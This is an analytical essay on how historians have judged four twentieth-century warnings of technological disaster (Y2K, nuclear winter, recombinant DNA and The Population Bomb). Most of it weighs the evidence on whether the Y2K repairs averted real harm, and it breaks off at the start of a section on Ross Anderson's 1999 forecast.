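# How historians have judged past warnings of technological disaster, and what this offers the history of AI risk

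## The four warnings and the questions historians ask of them

A warning of technological disaster is a public claim that a technology, or the way people live with it, will do great harm unless people change course. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use four such warnings from the twentieth century as models: the alarm over the Y2K computer bug, the theory of nuclear winter, the debate on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the forecast of mass famine in Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*. Historians, economists, climate modellers and people who took part have judged all four. They could do so knowing what happened after the warnings, which nobody can yet do for AI. They still disagree, partly because they answer different questions and use different evidence.

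### Y2K, 1993–2000

Early programmers wrote the year with two digits because computer memory was expensive, so a computer might take "00" to mean 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, made the problem famous in September 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. (He did not write the headline, and he told IT World Canada that he was not the first or only person to raise the problem, just the loudest.) He warned of massive disruption and a recession, according to EBSCO's reference entry *Y2K "Crisis"*. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes other people's fears of blackouts, a failed water supply and lost bank records. Companies and governments spent years correcting dates, at an estimated cost of $100 billion in the United States alone. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) describes the small failures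 that followed, including a century's worth of late fees at a video rental store and a malfunction at a nuclear plant in Tennessee. It also describes the mockery that came afterward, when people called the whole thing a hoax.

### Nuclear winter, from 1982–83

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block out much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS, from their initials) calculated the effect on temperatures. In their main scenario, an exchange of 5,000 megatons, the land cooled to minus 20 °C within about a month. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", as Physics Today reported at the time. Sagan, already a celebrity, publicized the findings and called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Congress held hearings and required the Defense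 Department to report on the subject. Research had nearly stopped by 1994, then revived in 2007 with studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. No nuclear war has taken place, and Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) call the science unresolved in their literature review, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to about 1980

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard how an enzyme made such splicing easy, and the next morning they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments with the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.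 Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume work under safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules a day later. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates the first substantive loosening of the rules to the end of 1978. None of the hazards the scientists debated has appeared.

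### The population bomb, from 1968

Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford, drafted *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne in about three weeks, and it was published under his name alone in May 1968. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* places it in a wider alarm about population, during which international organisations paid for programmes to cut births in poor countries. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for water, ration cards or medical care, and more than eight million Indians underwent the operation in 1975 alone. Famine killed four to five million people worldwide during the 1970s, most of them because of war, and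 the world's death rate did not jump. The share of people who went hungry fell from about one in four when the book appeared to about one in ten half a century later.

### Three questions in place of one verdict

Short retellings tend to summarize each case in one word: "averted" for Y2K, "disputed" for nuclear winter, "heeded" for recombinant DNA, and "discredited" for the population bomb. These words describe different things, so they don't belong on a single scale. "Heeded" describes what people did after the warning, and people can heed a warning about something harmless. "Disputed" describes the state of expert opinion. "Averted" combines two claims, that the harm did not occur and that it would have occurred if nobody had acted.

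"Discredited" is the hardest of the four terms to interpret, because it concerns the standing of an idea or its author, which can fall for reasons other than error. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation in 2018, grants that Ehrlich made serious mistakes but attributes much of his loss of standing to American politics: the fight over abortion, a new school of market economists, and the optimism of the Reagan years. Hoff thinks the warning deserves a new hearing. The dispute has continued since Ehrlich's death in March 2026. When a leading scientific journal printed a tribute calling him a visionary, Demsas replied in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) that the tribute had left out the coercion he wanted.

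It is clearer to ask three questions separately. Did people act on the warning? Did the harm occur? Would it have occurred if they had not acted? The table gives brief answers, and a cell begins with "Disputed" if historians and other investigators disagree on the answer.

| Warning | Did people act on it? | Did the harm come? | Would it have come without the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes, with years of repairs | Only small, scattered failures | Disputed: places that repaired little also had few problems |
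| Nuclear winter | Disputed: hearings and studies, but no proven effect on arsenals | No, since no nuclear war took place | Disputed: modellers disagree about the cooling, and nobody knows how close war was |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, with a pause and then rules | No known case | Disputed: most biologists now say no, but historians ask how they came to agree |
| Population bomb | Disputed: coercive programmes followed, but the book's share in them is unclear | Famines, far smaller than the forecast | Disputed: farming improved and birth rates fell, for many reasons |

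The column on action is hard to fill in for nuclear winter, because action that followed the warning was not necessarily caused by it. Many people responded to the warning, but it is hard to name a decision it changed. The American and Soviet arsenals did shrink from the late 1980s on, and some people have given the warning part of the credit, but Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence for this. They also describe how politicians and scientists used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. Sagan cited it for disarmament, and President Reagan cited it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. The Defense Department concluded in 1985 that the findings only strengthened existing policy.

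Accounts of the influence of Ehrlich's book also differ. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), written for *Nature*, says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Hoff calls the book's impact fleeting, and perhaps even harmful to the movement for slower population growth. Both could be right, since Hoff writes mainly about American politics and the obituary's claims concern other countries. To find out, a historian would have to trace who in Delhi or Beijing read what, and when.

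Whether the predicted harm came is less open to dispute, though nuclear winter needs a caveat. That warning was about what would follow a nuclear war, so decades without one neither confirm nor refute it. Ehrlich insisted half a century after his book that the fall in hunger was only a temporary reprieve, but that is a new forecast with a later date and doesn't make his forecast about the 1970s correct.

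### What would have happened otherwise

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had people acted differently. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's Y2K effort, boarded a flight to New York on the last evening of 1999 to show the public that the country was ready. Twenty years later he offered Uenuma a counterfactual: "If nobody had done anything, I wouldn't have taken the flight."

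People who think the planes would have been fine anyway regard Y2K as a *false alarm*, meaning a warning of a hazard that was absent or far smaller than stated. An averted hazard looks the same afterwards, because successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed (the prevention paradox). Uenuma remarks that doomsayers and naysayers could both claim that a quiet New Year proved them right. Recombinant DNA may be a better example. Biologists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a known harm to public health, and most of them now believe that the danger was never there. Even if they are right, the 1974 warning may still have been sensible given what Berg's committee knew.

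The wording of a warning affects what its author can claim afterwards. De Jager wanted people to fix the machines, so a calm January is compatible with his having been right. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent the rise in deaths. Taken at his word, he cannot say that better farming saved him from being wrong, because better farming was one of the things that were not supposed to be enough. (He also told readers that his scenarios were possibilities and not predictions, which is one reason why people still argue over how to read him.)

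### How the telling shapes the judgement

*Historiography* means the ways historians have written about an event, including their evidence, methods and framing. Two accounts of the Asilomar meeting show how much these choices can matter. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy, begins his account with the chemistry of genes in 1944 and ends it with a show of hands in a chapel. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright treats Asilomar as one episode among many. She compares American with British policy and follows industry, failed legislation and the later dismantling of the controls. Fredrickson's readers will mostly wonder whether the scientists behaved well, while Wright's are more likely to ask who got to set the rules.

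*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once one knows it. To guard against it, Fredrickson sets a rule that anyone who judges Asilomar must ignore both the benefits of the research and the fact that none of the imagined hazards turned up in the following fifteen years. Berg judged his own decision in a similar way in a television interview in March 1977, when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes his reply that it had been the right thing to do "in that time and place". Fredrickson's rule is good for judging a decision but wrong for finding out whether the bacteria were dangerous, because the years without an accident are among the best evidence on that question.

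*Symmetry* is the rule that historians should explain the beliefs people now hold true and the beliefs they now hold false by the same kinds of causes. A historian who follows it looks for interests and pressures behind the biologists' later confidence as well as behind their fears of 1974, rather than attributing the fears to the mood of the times and the confidence to the facts. Wright treats the end of the hazard debate as an event that needs explaining too. She devotes part of her book to the meetings at which experts reassessed the risk, and one of her headings puts the phrase "new evidence" in quotation marks. This approach does not imply that the experts were wrong to relax, since the biology has to be settled by other means.

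### The evidence, and what each kind can answer

Much of what people know about Y2K comes from *participant accounts*, the memoirs, lectures, interviews and official reports of those who took part. These are good sources for what people did, and they sometimes include small experiments. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, de Jager recalls setting his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switching it off, waiting ten minutes and starting it again. It gave the year as 1984. The test showed that his computer had the fault, but not what thousands of such faults would do together. In a Gulf Times opinion piece, someone who had worked on the repairs writes that the work prevented tens of thousands of failures. The same writer describes a medical program that went wrong in January 2000, after which women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests.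 The medical case counts for more than the total because the harm occurred, whereas the total rests on the word of a person with years of work to defend.

Comparing places that prepared with places that didn't is a more direct way to judge what would have happened without the repairs. Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem* summarises the case made by critics of the Y2K effort, who point to countries, schools and small businesses that had repaired little and still had few problems. These places would show what inaction led to if they resembled the careful ones in every other respect. That is doubtful, because a country with fewer computers had less to go wrong.

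An *archival history* is based on letters, minutes, drafts and other records made at the time. An enormous number of these records exist for recombinant DNA. Wright (online 2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, suggests that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come from a laboratory. Such records are the best evidence of whether people acted because of a warning and what else they wanted, but they cannot show whether a hybrid bacterium would have made anyone ill.

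For nuclear winter there is nobody to compare and, fortunately, no event to examine, so all claims about its effect on the climate depend on theory, analogies such as forest fires, and computer simulation. New simulations can change estimates of what the smoke would do after a given war, but they cannot show whether the warning made such a war less likely.

The last kind of evidence is *forecast scoring*, which means checking dated predictions against what happened. Ehrlich's book suits this method unusually well because it gives dates and magnitudes. But the method only checks whether the harm came, so a failed prediction of famine gets the same score whether farmers prevented the famine or it was never coming.

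## Y2K in the records of the people who repaired it

The people who repaired computers before 2000 left test results, progress reports and lawsuits, and some later gave lectures or wrote memoirs. They made many of these records before anyone knew what would happen when the date changed. This makes them useful, because a quiet New Year's Day is poor evidence of how dangerous the bug had been.

### The prevention paradox

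The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose named the prevention paradox in 1981, though he meant something slightly different by it than people do now. He was comparing measures for a whole population with treatment for the few people at high risk, and noticed that a measure can greatly benefit a community while offering little to each person who takes part. When Britain began mass vaccination against diphtheria in the 1940s, for example, doctors had to immunise roughly 600 children to save one life. Rose worried that people would have little personal reason to join a programme that would probably do nothing for them.

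In Rose's cases the benefit is still visible in the population as a whole. A health ministry can count diphtheria deaths before and after vaccination and see that they fell. The later meaning, which people apply to Y2K, concerns prevention whose benefit can't be measured this way. The year 2000 began only once, so no one can compare it with what would have happened without the repairs. In a radio interview transcribed in KSJD's *Y2K*, the historian Zachary Loeb said that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

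The quiet January therefore fits a repaired hazard and a trivial one equally well, but it did rule out a serious hazard that the repairs had failed to remove. Many people had feared such a hazard. They could take the quiet as some evidence that the repairs were good and some evidence that the hazard was small, but they couldn't tell from it which was nearer the truth.

Writers have disagreed about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, a 2005 eWeek column, argued that they had not. Loeb's 2019 Star Tribune essay, *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*, argued that people can laugh at Y2K only because others took it seriously and acted. *Distributing liability*, Dylan Mulvin's 2020 history of Y2K's legal battles, describes cheerful memos written after the rollover by repairers who already accepted that nobody would fully appreciate their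 work, since nothing large had broken.

Going further requires evidence about unrepaired machines. Most of the people who saw them in that state had tested them before 2000 or run into trouble early.

### How a two-digit date goes wrong

Thomas explains that a program that stores only two digits of the year sorts, compares and subtracts dates incorrectly when the earlier date falls in the twentieth century and the later one in the twenty-first. Loeb (2024) works through the subtraction in *What to Know About the Real Y2K Problem Before You Watch Y2K*. To calculate the age in 1999 of someone born in 1950, a program subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gets 49. A year later, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. It may then print the −50, pass it to another program or stop.

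Comparisons of two-digit years failed first, because expiry dates reached 2000 before the calendar did. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00, and its stock system rejected the tins as more than 80 years old. Thomas recalls in Columbia Engineering's oral history that the company reordered and the same thing happened again. Sorting errors can be harder to notice, because new records move to the front of a file, where later steps may miss them. One automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve, because 99 is larger than 00 and the old bulletin was therefore sorted as the latest.

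Some programmers had also used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years normally aren't leap years but forgot the exception for those divisible by 400, so their programs got 2000 wrong, although the simple rule of a leap year every four years would have got it right. Many personal computers had a clock chip that updated only two digits of the year, and one common version of their start-up software set the year back to 1994, which no program could override. The owner had to replace either the chip that held this software or the whole computer. The problem mattered outside offices too, because factories used such computers to control equipment.

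The New York Review of Books pointed out that a typical firm whose business ran well on two-digit dates had little reason to change its programs until the end of the century approached. Mulvin reports that Bank of America offered a plaque in the 1980s to the first employee who found a Year 2000 problem, and began repairing its code in 1996.

Programmers had two main remedies. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive because every connected program and file had to change too. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 means 1920 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was cheaper but stops working once dates pass the end of the window. Either way, they first had to know what programs they had. Thomas once spoke to 60 heads of computing from one large British group, and none was confident they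 could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

### Clocks turned forward

The simplest way to test how an unrepaired system would handle the year 2000 was to set its clock forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the plant's clocks to 31 December 1999. Robert Eaton, the company's chairman, said the test produced many surprises. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid anyone.

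This is good evidence for a narrow claim. More than two years before the date, Chrysler's staff saw how part of one plant would have behaved without repairs, so the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. But a guard can open a locked gate with a key, and a foreman can record hours by hand when the time clock is broken, at least for a while. Eaton's remark also doesn't establish whether the production line would have run.

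The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run factory equipment, and found that 83 of them, about 10 percent, used dates. Of those 83, 4 percent had a fault that would matter in 2000. Four percent of 83 is 3.3, so almost certainly three devices were faulty, or about one in 277 tested.

Only three of the 832 devices were bad, but any one of them could have stopped a production line. Kraft listed all its controllers as critical for food safety reasons. If a controller fails or gives wrong readings, Kraft has to stop the process it controls, because cooking can't go on unmonitored, and destroy any batch that might not have been properly cooked. Kraft had no way of finding the three bad devices without testing the other 829. This is another example of Rose's original paradox, since those 829 tests found nothing.

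The Kraft result also supports the sceptics on the size of the whole problem. In 1998 a British government campaign had told businesses that about 5 percent of embedded systems (computer chips built into other equipment) failed Year 2000 compliance tests, and typically 15 percent in manufacturing. Kraft's rate was under half of one percent. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported an even larger drop in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail, but an analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent. There were about seven billion embedded systems in the world in 1996, according to a British government report that Thomas cites. On that count, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

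Part of the gap may come from what people meant by failure. The final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, noted that a chip's "failure" often meant that it gave managers wrong information while the equipment kept working. Too often, its staff wrote, nobody asked "So what?" They believed that much financial and business software, however, would have stopped completely. Records from before 2000 therefore count against both simple stories, since some machines would have failed, but the danger from chips, which dominated worries about electricity and telephones, was far smaller than experts believed a year before the date.

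On 31 December 1996 the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days it had counted that year from 366, got zero where its program required a positive number, and shut everything down. The stoppage damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time, switched to manual control and kept working. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and it shows that a trivial date error could damage machinery and that a few hours' warning could save millions of dollars. It doesn't show how common Y2K faults were, because this fault came from the extra day of a leap year and not from the change of century.

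Thomas took the Chrysler, Kraft and aluminium stories from a notice that the Cooperation Center issued in 1999, when its job was to get people to act. The notice places the first aluminium plant in Western Australia and, a few lines later, in New Zealand, which suggests that the story had passed through several hands. His other examples also come from sources of varying quality, which he discloses. His own consultants told him about a serious error they had found on BP's oil platforms. The head of the Y2K project for London's Millennium Dome told him that errors in a clock test there ran off the bottom of the screen before anyone could read them. He cites a website for the story of a Swedish nuclear reactor whose computers shut it down during a test in 1998. The British Ministry of Defence is a more reliable source, because it had nothing to gain by admitting in 1998 that the bug would have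 stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing back.

### Failures that happened anyway

Some unrepaired systems failed in ordinary use before 2000 because their programs already had to process dates in the new century. Mulvin describes Produce Palace, a Michigan supermarket whose new cash registers crashed, for up to five hours at a time, when a customer used a credit card that expired after 1999. The shop sued the manufacturer in July 1997, in what became known as the first Y2K lawsuit, and settled for $250,000. A lawsuit is a useful record because the defendant has every reason to contest the claims, but this one settled, so no court ruled on the facts. In late December 1999, card machines across Britain began to refuse cards because their software checked dates four working days ahead.

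Early failures also helped people judge how many programs were still broken. If many programs that worked with future dates had remained unrepaired, failures should have increased during 1999. Thomas told Columbia Engineering that he saw no such increase and so felt fairly confident by the end of the year, though he still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water.

The gravest harm in these accounts came from PathLAN, a laboratory computer system that nine British hospitals used. From January 2000 it miscalculated the birth dates of pregnant women, and a mother's age is a main factor in estimating the risk of Down's syndrome. Mulvin reports that 154 women at Sheffield's Northern General Hospital received wrong results from prenatal tests and that at least two terminations followed from the error. The program had worked properly for the previous decade, and after the error began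 it kept running and producing results that looked normal. According to Thomas, the mistake was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

Lists of Y2K failures are probably incomplete, because people notice when a system stops but may never notice when it gives believable wrong answers. The senators argued that the lists are also incomplete because no company or country gains by reporting its own mistakes. They counted 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, that reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's official website, although reliable news services had described many incidents in those countries.

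But some items on the lists may be overstated. Thomas includes 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors, citing a news page that has since disappeared. Loeb, in his Star Tribune essay, mentions "problems" at more than a dozen nuclear plants, which could mean something as minor as a wrong date on a printout. The senators concluded that no incident anywhere had caused serious disruption. Loeb's wording is safer until someone finds the plants' own logs.

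A few of the worst failures came from the repairs. Because of a faulty fix, the Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the rollover, and it received very little data for several days afterwards. An Australian utility that had hurriedly replaced its systems could no longer send accurate bills or collect payments. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case. These failures belong in any full account of the damage from Y2K, but they are not evidence that the original bug was dangerous.

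### What the official authors had at stake

The senators published their findings as *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* on 29 February 2000, the day their committee disbanded. They gave several pages to their own work, including 35 hearings and hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. They judged that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary, citing the testimony and research that had convinced them in 1998 and early 1999. This is a fair defence of their decision, of the kind Fredrickson wanted for Asilomar, but it does not settle whether the danger was real.

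The senators' report is more useful where it counts against them, as when they admitted that the low level of disruption abroad had surprised them. They offered possible explanations, for instance that countries which started late had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. These explanations may well be right, but the senators thought of them after seeing the result.

President Clinton's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, was the main source of official information during the rollover. It had set up more than 20 working groups, each made up of a federal agency and an industry's trade associations. For the New Year it ran an information centre with some 175 to 200 staff, where each industry counted as "green" unless someone in it reported trouble. The Council therefore knew mostly what companies and agencies chose to tell it. A few weeks later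 Koskinen testified that he did not know a single person working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. They no doubt believed this, but people who had spent years on the problem were unlikely to think otherwise.

The Cooperation Center's staff wrote that Y2K, left alone, would have seriously disrupted vital services, and a few paragraphs later that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". They presented their report as the story as they and the national Y2K coordinators saw it. The coordinators reviewed the final draft, and the staff took account of every comment. Four independent reviewers also read it. One lesson the staff drew was that the coordinators had nearly always predicted outcomes better than outsiders did. Some critics had pointed to countries that prepared little, an argument the economist John Quiggin has made at length. The staff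 described such criticism as second-guessing by people not directly involved.

These authors had more than their reputations at stake, because both groups had a next project in mind. The senators wanted Congress to turn to protecting critical infrastructure from hackers and terrorists, and the Center's director suggested that his network could be a model for solving other international problems. If Y2K had been a mostly harmless problem, it would have been a weaker precedent for either project.

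Thomas had a commercial interest as well, and he tells his audience at the start that he led Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s. He says that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to sell their services, and that some exaggeration was needed to get attention. He also says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. He calls the usual estimate of the worldwide cost, $300 billion to $500 billion, poorly evidenced. These admissions about his own trade make the rest of his account more trustworthy, though he is still judging work that he sold.

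People with less to defend remember it differently. Clifford Stoll, a Berkeley astronomer and a vocal critic of the alarm, told Columbia Engineering that computers had shown wrong dates and times throughout the 1980s and 1990s without serious consequences. His is an argument from the years before 2000, so the paradox doesn't touch it. Thomas's lecture contains a reply, that Y2K differed from ordinary errors because it could make very many systems fail at once. But Thomas also accepts that systems turned out to depend on one another less tightly than people had feared, which gives Stoll back some of the ground. (Stoll had a public position to protect too.)

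Leigh Claire La Berge took a job on a large company's Y2K project soon after college. According to Literary Hub, which published part of her account, she worked alongside staff of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen. Her team mailed a questionnaire to the company's partners in radio, television and newspapers to find out whether they were ready. Longreads introduces her story as one of futility. Hers was one office among many thousands, but the large totals for Y2K spending must include a lot of similar paperwork as well as work on programs.

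### How two historians use the records

Mulvin calls Y2K a "historiographic challenge" because everyone knows what didn't happen but can't be certain what might have. He therefore studies things that fear of the bug demonstrably caused, including tests, repairs and a law.

The Y2K Act of July 1999 made it harder to sue over date failures. It gave companies 90 days to fix a fault and capped punitive damages against small firms. Most importantly, it made most defendants liable only for their own share of the blame. Under the usual American rule, a plaintiff could collect a whole award from one defendant if the others couldn't pay, so the richest company involved tended to pay for the rest.

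Mulvin reconstructs the fight over the bill partly from the files of David Beier, domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had long wanted limits on such lawsuits, led the coalition that drafted the industry's demands. Trial lawyers, who had seen Y2K as a business opportunity, argued that companies protected from lawsuits would have less reason to make repairs. Republicans hoped to force Gore to choose between the lawyers, who gave heavily to Democrats, and the technology companies he was courting. Clinton signed the bill after the White House had threatened for months to veto it.

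People used the warning to get what they already wanted, much as Sagan and Reagan did with nuclear winter, and they would have done so whether the danger from the bug was large or small. The Act may also have left historians fewer later court files like the one from Produce Palace, because it discouraged lawsuits and gave companies three months to fix problems quietly.

Mulvin also found records of two groups with opposite expectations in the archives. The Center for Y2K and Society brought together citizens who believed that the consequences would be disastrous, while the International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to calm people down. After January 2000, both described the preparations as a unique experience of collective action. Their agreement carries some weight, but it concerns the experience of preparing and doesn't show how serious the danger was. In an earlier conference paper, *Embedded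 dangers*, Mulvin (2016) set out to explain how the risks "were ultimately exaggerated" and how the campaign taught the public about its dependence on computers. In the later article he objects to treating Y2K as a punchline, which is compatible with his earlier position because people can exaggerate the risks of a real fault.

Loeb (2023) sides more openly with the repairers. In his doctoral dissertation, *Approaching Midnight*, he argues against what he calls the "condescension of hindsight", the habit of treating Y2K as little more than a panic about technology. (The phrase echoes the historian E. P. Thompson, who wanted to rescue the poor of early industrial England from the condescension of posterity.) Scholars had given the panic serious attention. Philip and Harpold, for example, wrote of "informational millenarianism" in *‘Party Over, Oops, Out of Time’* and illustrated it with a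 Dürer print of the Apocalypse. Loeb studies the newspapers and the community groups that prepared for trouble, but also the work of programmers and the assessments of congressional committees.

He uses those sources to argue that the experts' forecast was milder than the one readers hold against them. In his 2024 essay, he writes that by the last months of 1999 people in the industry and in government agreed that Y2K would cause no more disruption than a winter storm, and that they were right. The predictions of planes falling from the sky came from television. This corrects the popular story, though the agreement may have been less complete than he suggests. The Cooperation Center recorded that some organisations still expected national or regional power failures, and that at the end of 1999 there was no consensus on how likely these were or how long they would last.

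Loeb's evidence concerns what people believed, and he goes beyond it when his 2019 essay states that the repairs averted the danger. The essay compares the $100 billion that Americans spent with the estimated cost of doing nothing, but gives no figure or source for that cost. As printed, the sentence says the spending dwarfed the cost of inaction, which would support the critics, but he surely meant the reverse. Estimating that cost would have to start with how many unrepaired systems would have failed in the same few days and how quickly people could have worked around them. The repairers had little reason to collect such numbers once they had fixed their own machines. Loeb's work on what they knew at the time can show that spending heavily was reasonable, but not whether a tenth of the money would have achieved the same result.

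## Y2K compared across those who prepared and those who did not

The repairers tested many faulty machines but had fixed most of them by January 2000, so they never saw what those machines would have done unrepaired. Other people entered the new year with their machines more or less untouched. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, based his case against the Y2K spending on what happened in those cases.

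### Quiggin's argument

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) first describes countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. Eastern European countries had more pressing worries and ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999, the British group Taskforce 2000 told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential staff from some embassies. Midnight passed in Europe, hours before New York, with no sign of trouble. The only European failure Quiggin mentions, in a footnote, is a wrong date on a Slovenian weekly magazine.

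Quiggin makes the same point about small organisations, writing that schools and small firms had few problems, if any, when they reopened after New Year, though he cites no survey for this. In October 1999 an American business lobby, the National Federation of Independent Business, found that more than half of the small firms exposed to the bug planned to ignore it. The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* puts their number at as many as 1.5 million employers, up from April. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reports that neither the lobby nor the government's Small Business Administration received any panicked calls on 3 January, the first business day of the year. Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* mentions a government finding, also from October, that over a third of American public school districts were not prepared for failures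 in heating, food service and payroll.

Quiggin also thinks people could have known most of this before the New Year. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new date then. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

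The inference from a quiet 1999 is weaker than it looks, because programmers had already repaired many of the accounting programs by the middle of that year. The lack of trouble in 1999, like that in the following January, could mean either that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. Quiggin's wording allows for this, since he puts the estimate at zero even without *additional* repairs. That is an argument for stopping in mid-1999, when much of the money had already been spent, rather than for never starting. A chart reprinted by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also shows that Gartner expected failures in embedded systems to spike at the rollover itself. A device that reads only the current date can't fail early. Quiggin argues separately that competent engineers would not have made such a device depend critically on the date, because it would then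 stop whenever someone changed its battery, and the tests of late 1999 supported him.

He concludes that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and that organisations wasted most of the money. Australians spent an estimated A$12 billion, close to 2 percent of a year's national income, and the world spent as much as US$500 billion. For most systems he would have preferred *fix on failure*, which means repairing a system only after it goes wrong. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation.

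The spending totals are uncertain. Quiggin suspects that A$12 billion is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most and spent only about half a billion. The senators attribute the US$500 billion figure to a journalist at *Newsweek*. The research firm IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion. After the event it interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and estimated that $66 billion to $76 billion of the spending had been excessive, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the total, well short of "most". But IDC inferred the excess from how mildly Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam were affected, so its estimate depends on the same kind of comparison as Quiggin's.

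### Why so few people argued for doing less

Quiggin focuses on the choice facing managers rather than on consultants, who profited from the scare but, he thinks, didn't invent it. A manager who argued for repairing systems only when they failed could expect modest thanks if nothing broke and a great deal of blame if something did. One who repaired everything was safe, because he could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs. American juries were hard on firms that had knowingly ignored a small risk, and jurors could easily understand this one. A doubter therefore bore most of the consequences of being wrong but shared the benefits of being right with everyone else. Quiggin points out that after January 2000 nobody sued the people who had overspent.

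Some evidence for this comes from inside the projects. Umpleby repeats a remark by the manager of a large British Y2K project, who expected the effects to be small but kept this from his worried superiors because he needed their commitment to make changes. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, predicted that firms in concentrated markets would copy their competitors' spending defensively, and that government agencies and regulated companies, which could pass on their costs, would try to find and fix everything.

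The legal part of the explanation is weaker. Quiggin says only English-speaking countries responded systematically on a large scale, partly because they share a tradition of suing for damages. But Sweden, which has no English legal tradition, ranked first when the International Y2K Cooperation Center compared 50 countries' spending, adjusted for the number of computer systems in each. The senators mention analysts who believed Denmark and the Netherlands, which also lack an English legal tradition, had spent as much per person as the United States.

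Incentives had earlier discouraged preparation. In 1986 the computer security manager of a British bank warned that the bank's new accounting software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. The board had already approved the software, his superiors were furious, and he resigned a few months later. The bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs. Over-preparing seems to have become the safe choice for managers only after the alarm had spread. Quiggin's account can therefore explain why the spending was hard to stop, but not how it started. It also can't be used to judge how large the hazard was, because managers afraid of blame would have spent heavily whether it was large or small.

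### A forecast from Cambridge

The story of the bank comes from Ross Anderson, who worked for the manager and later became a computer security researcher at Cambridge. He published his findings in *The Millennium Bug* on 11 December 1999, so knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced them.

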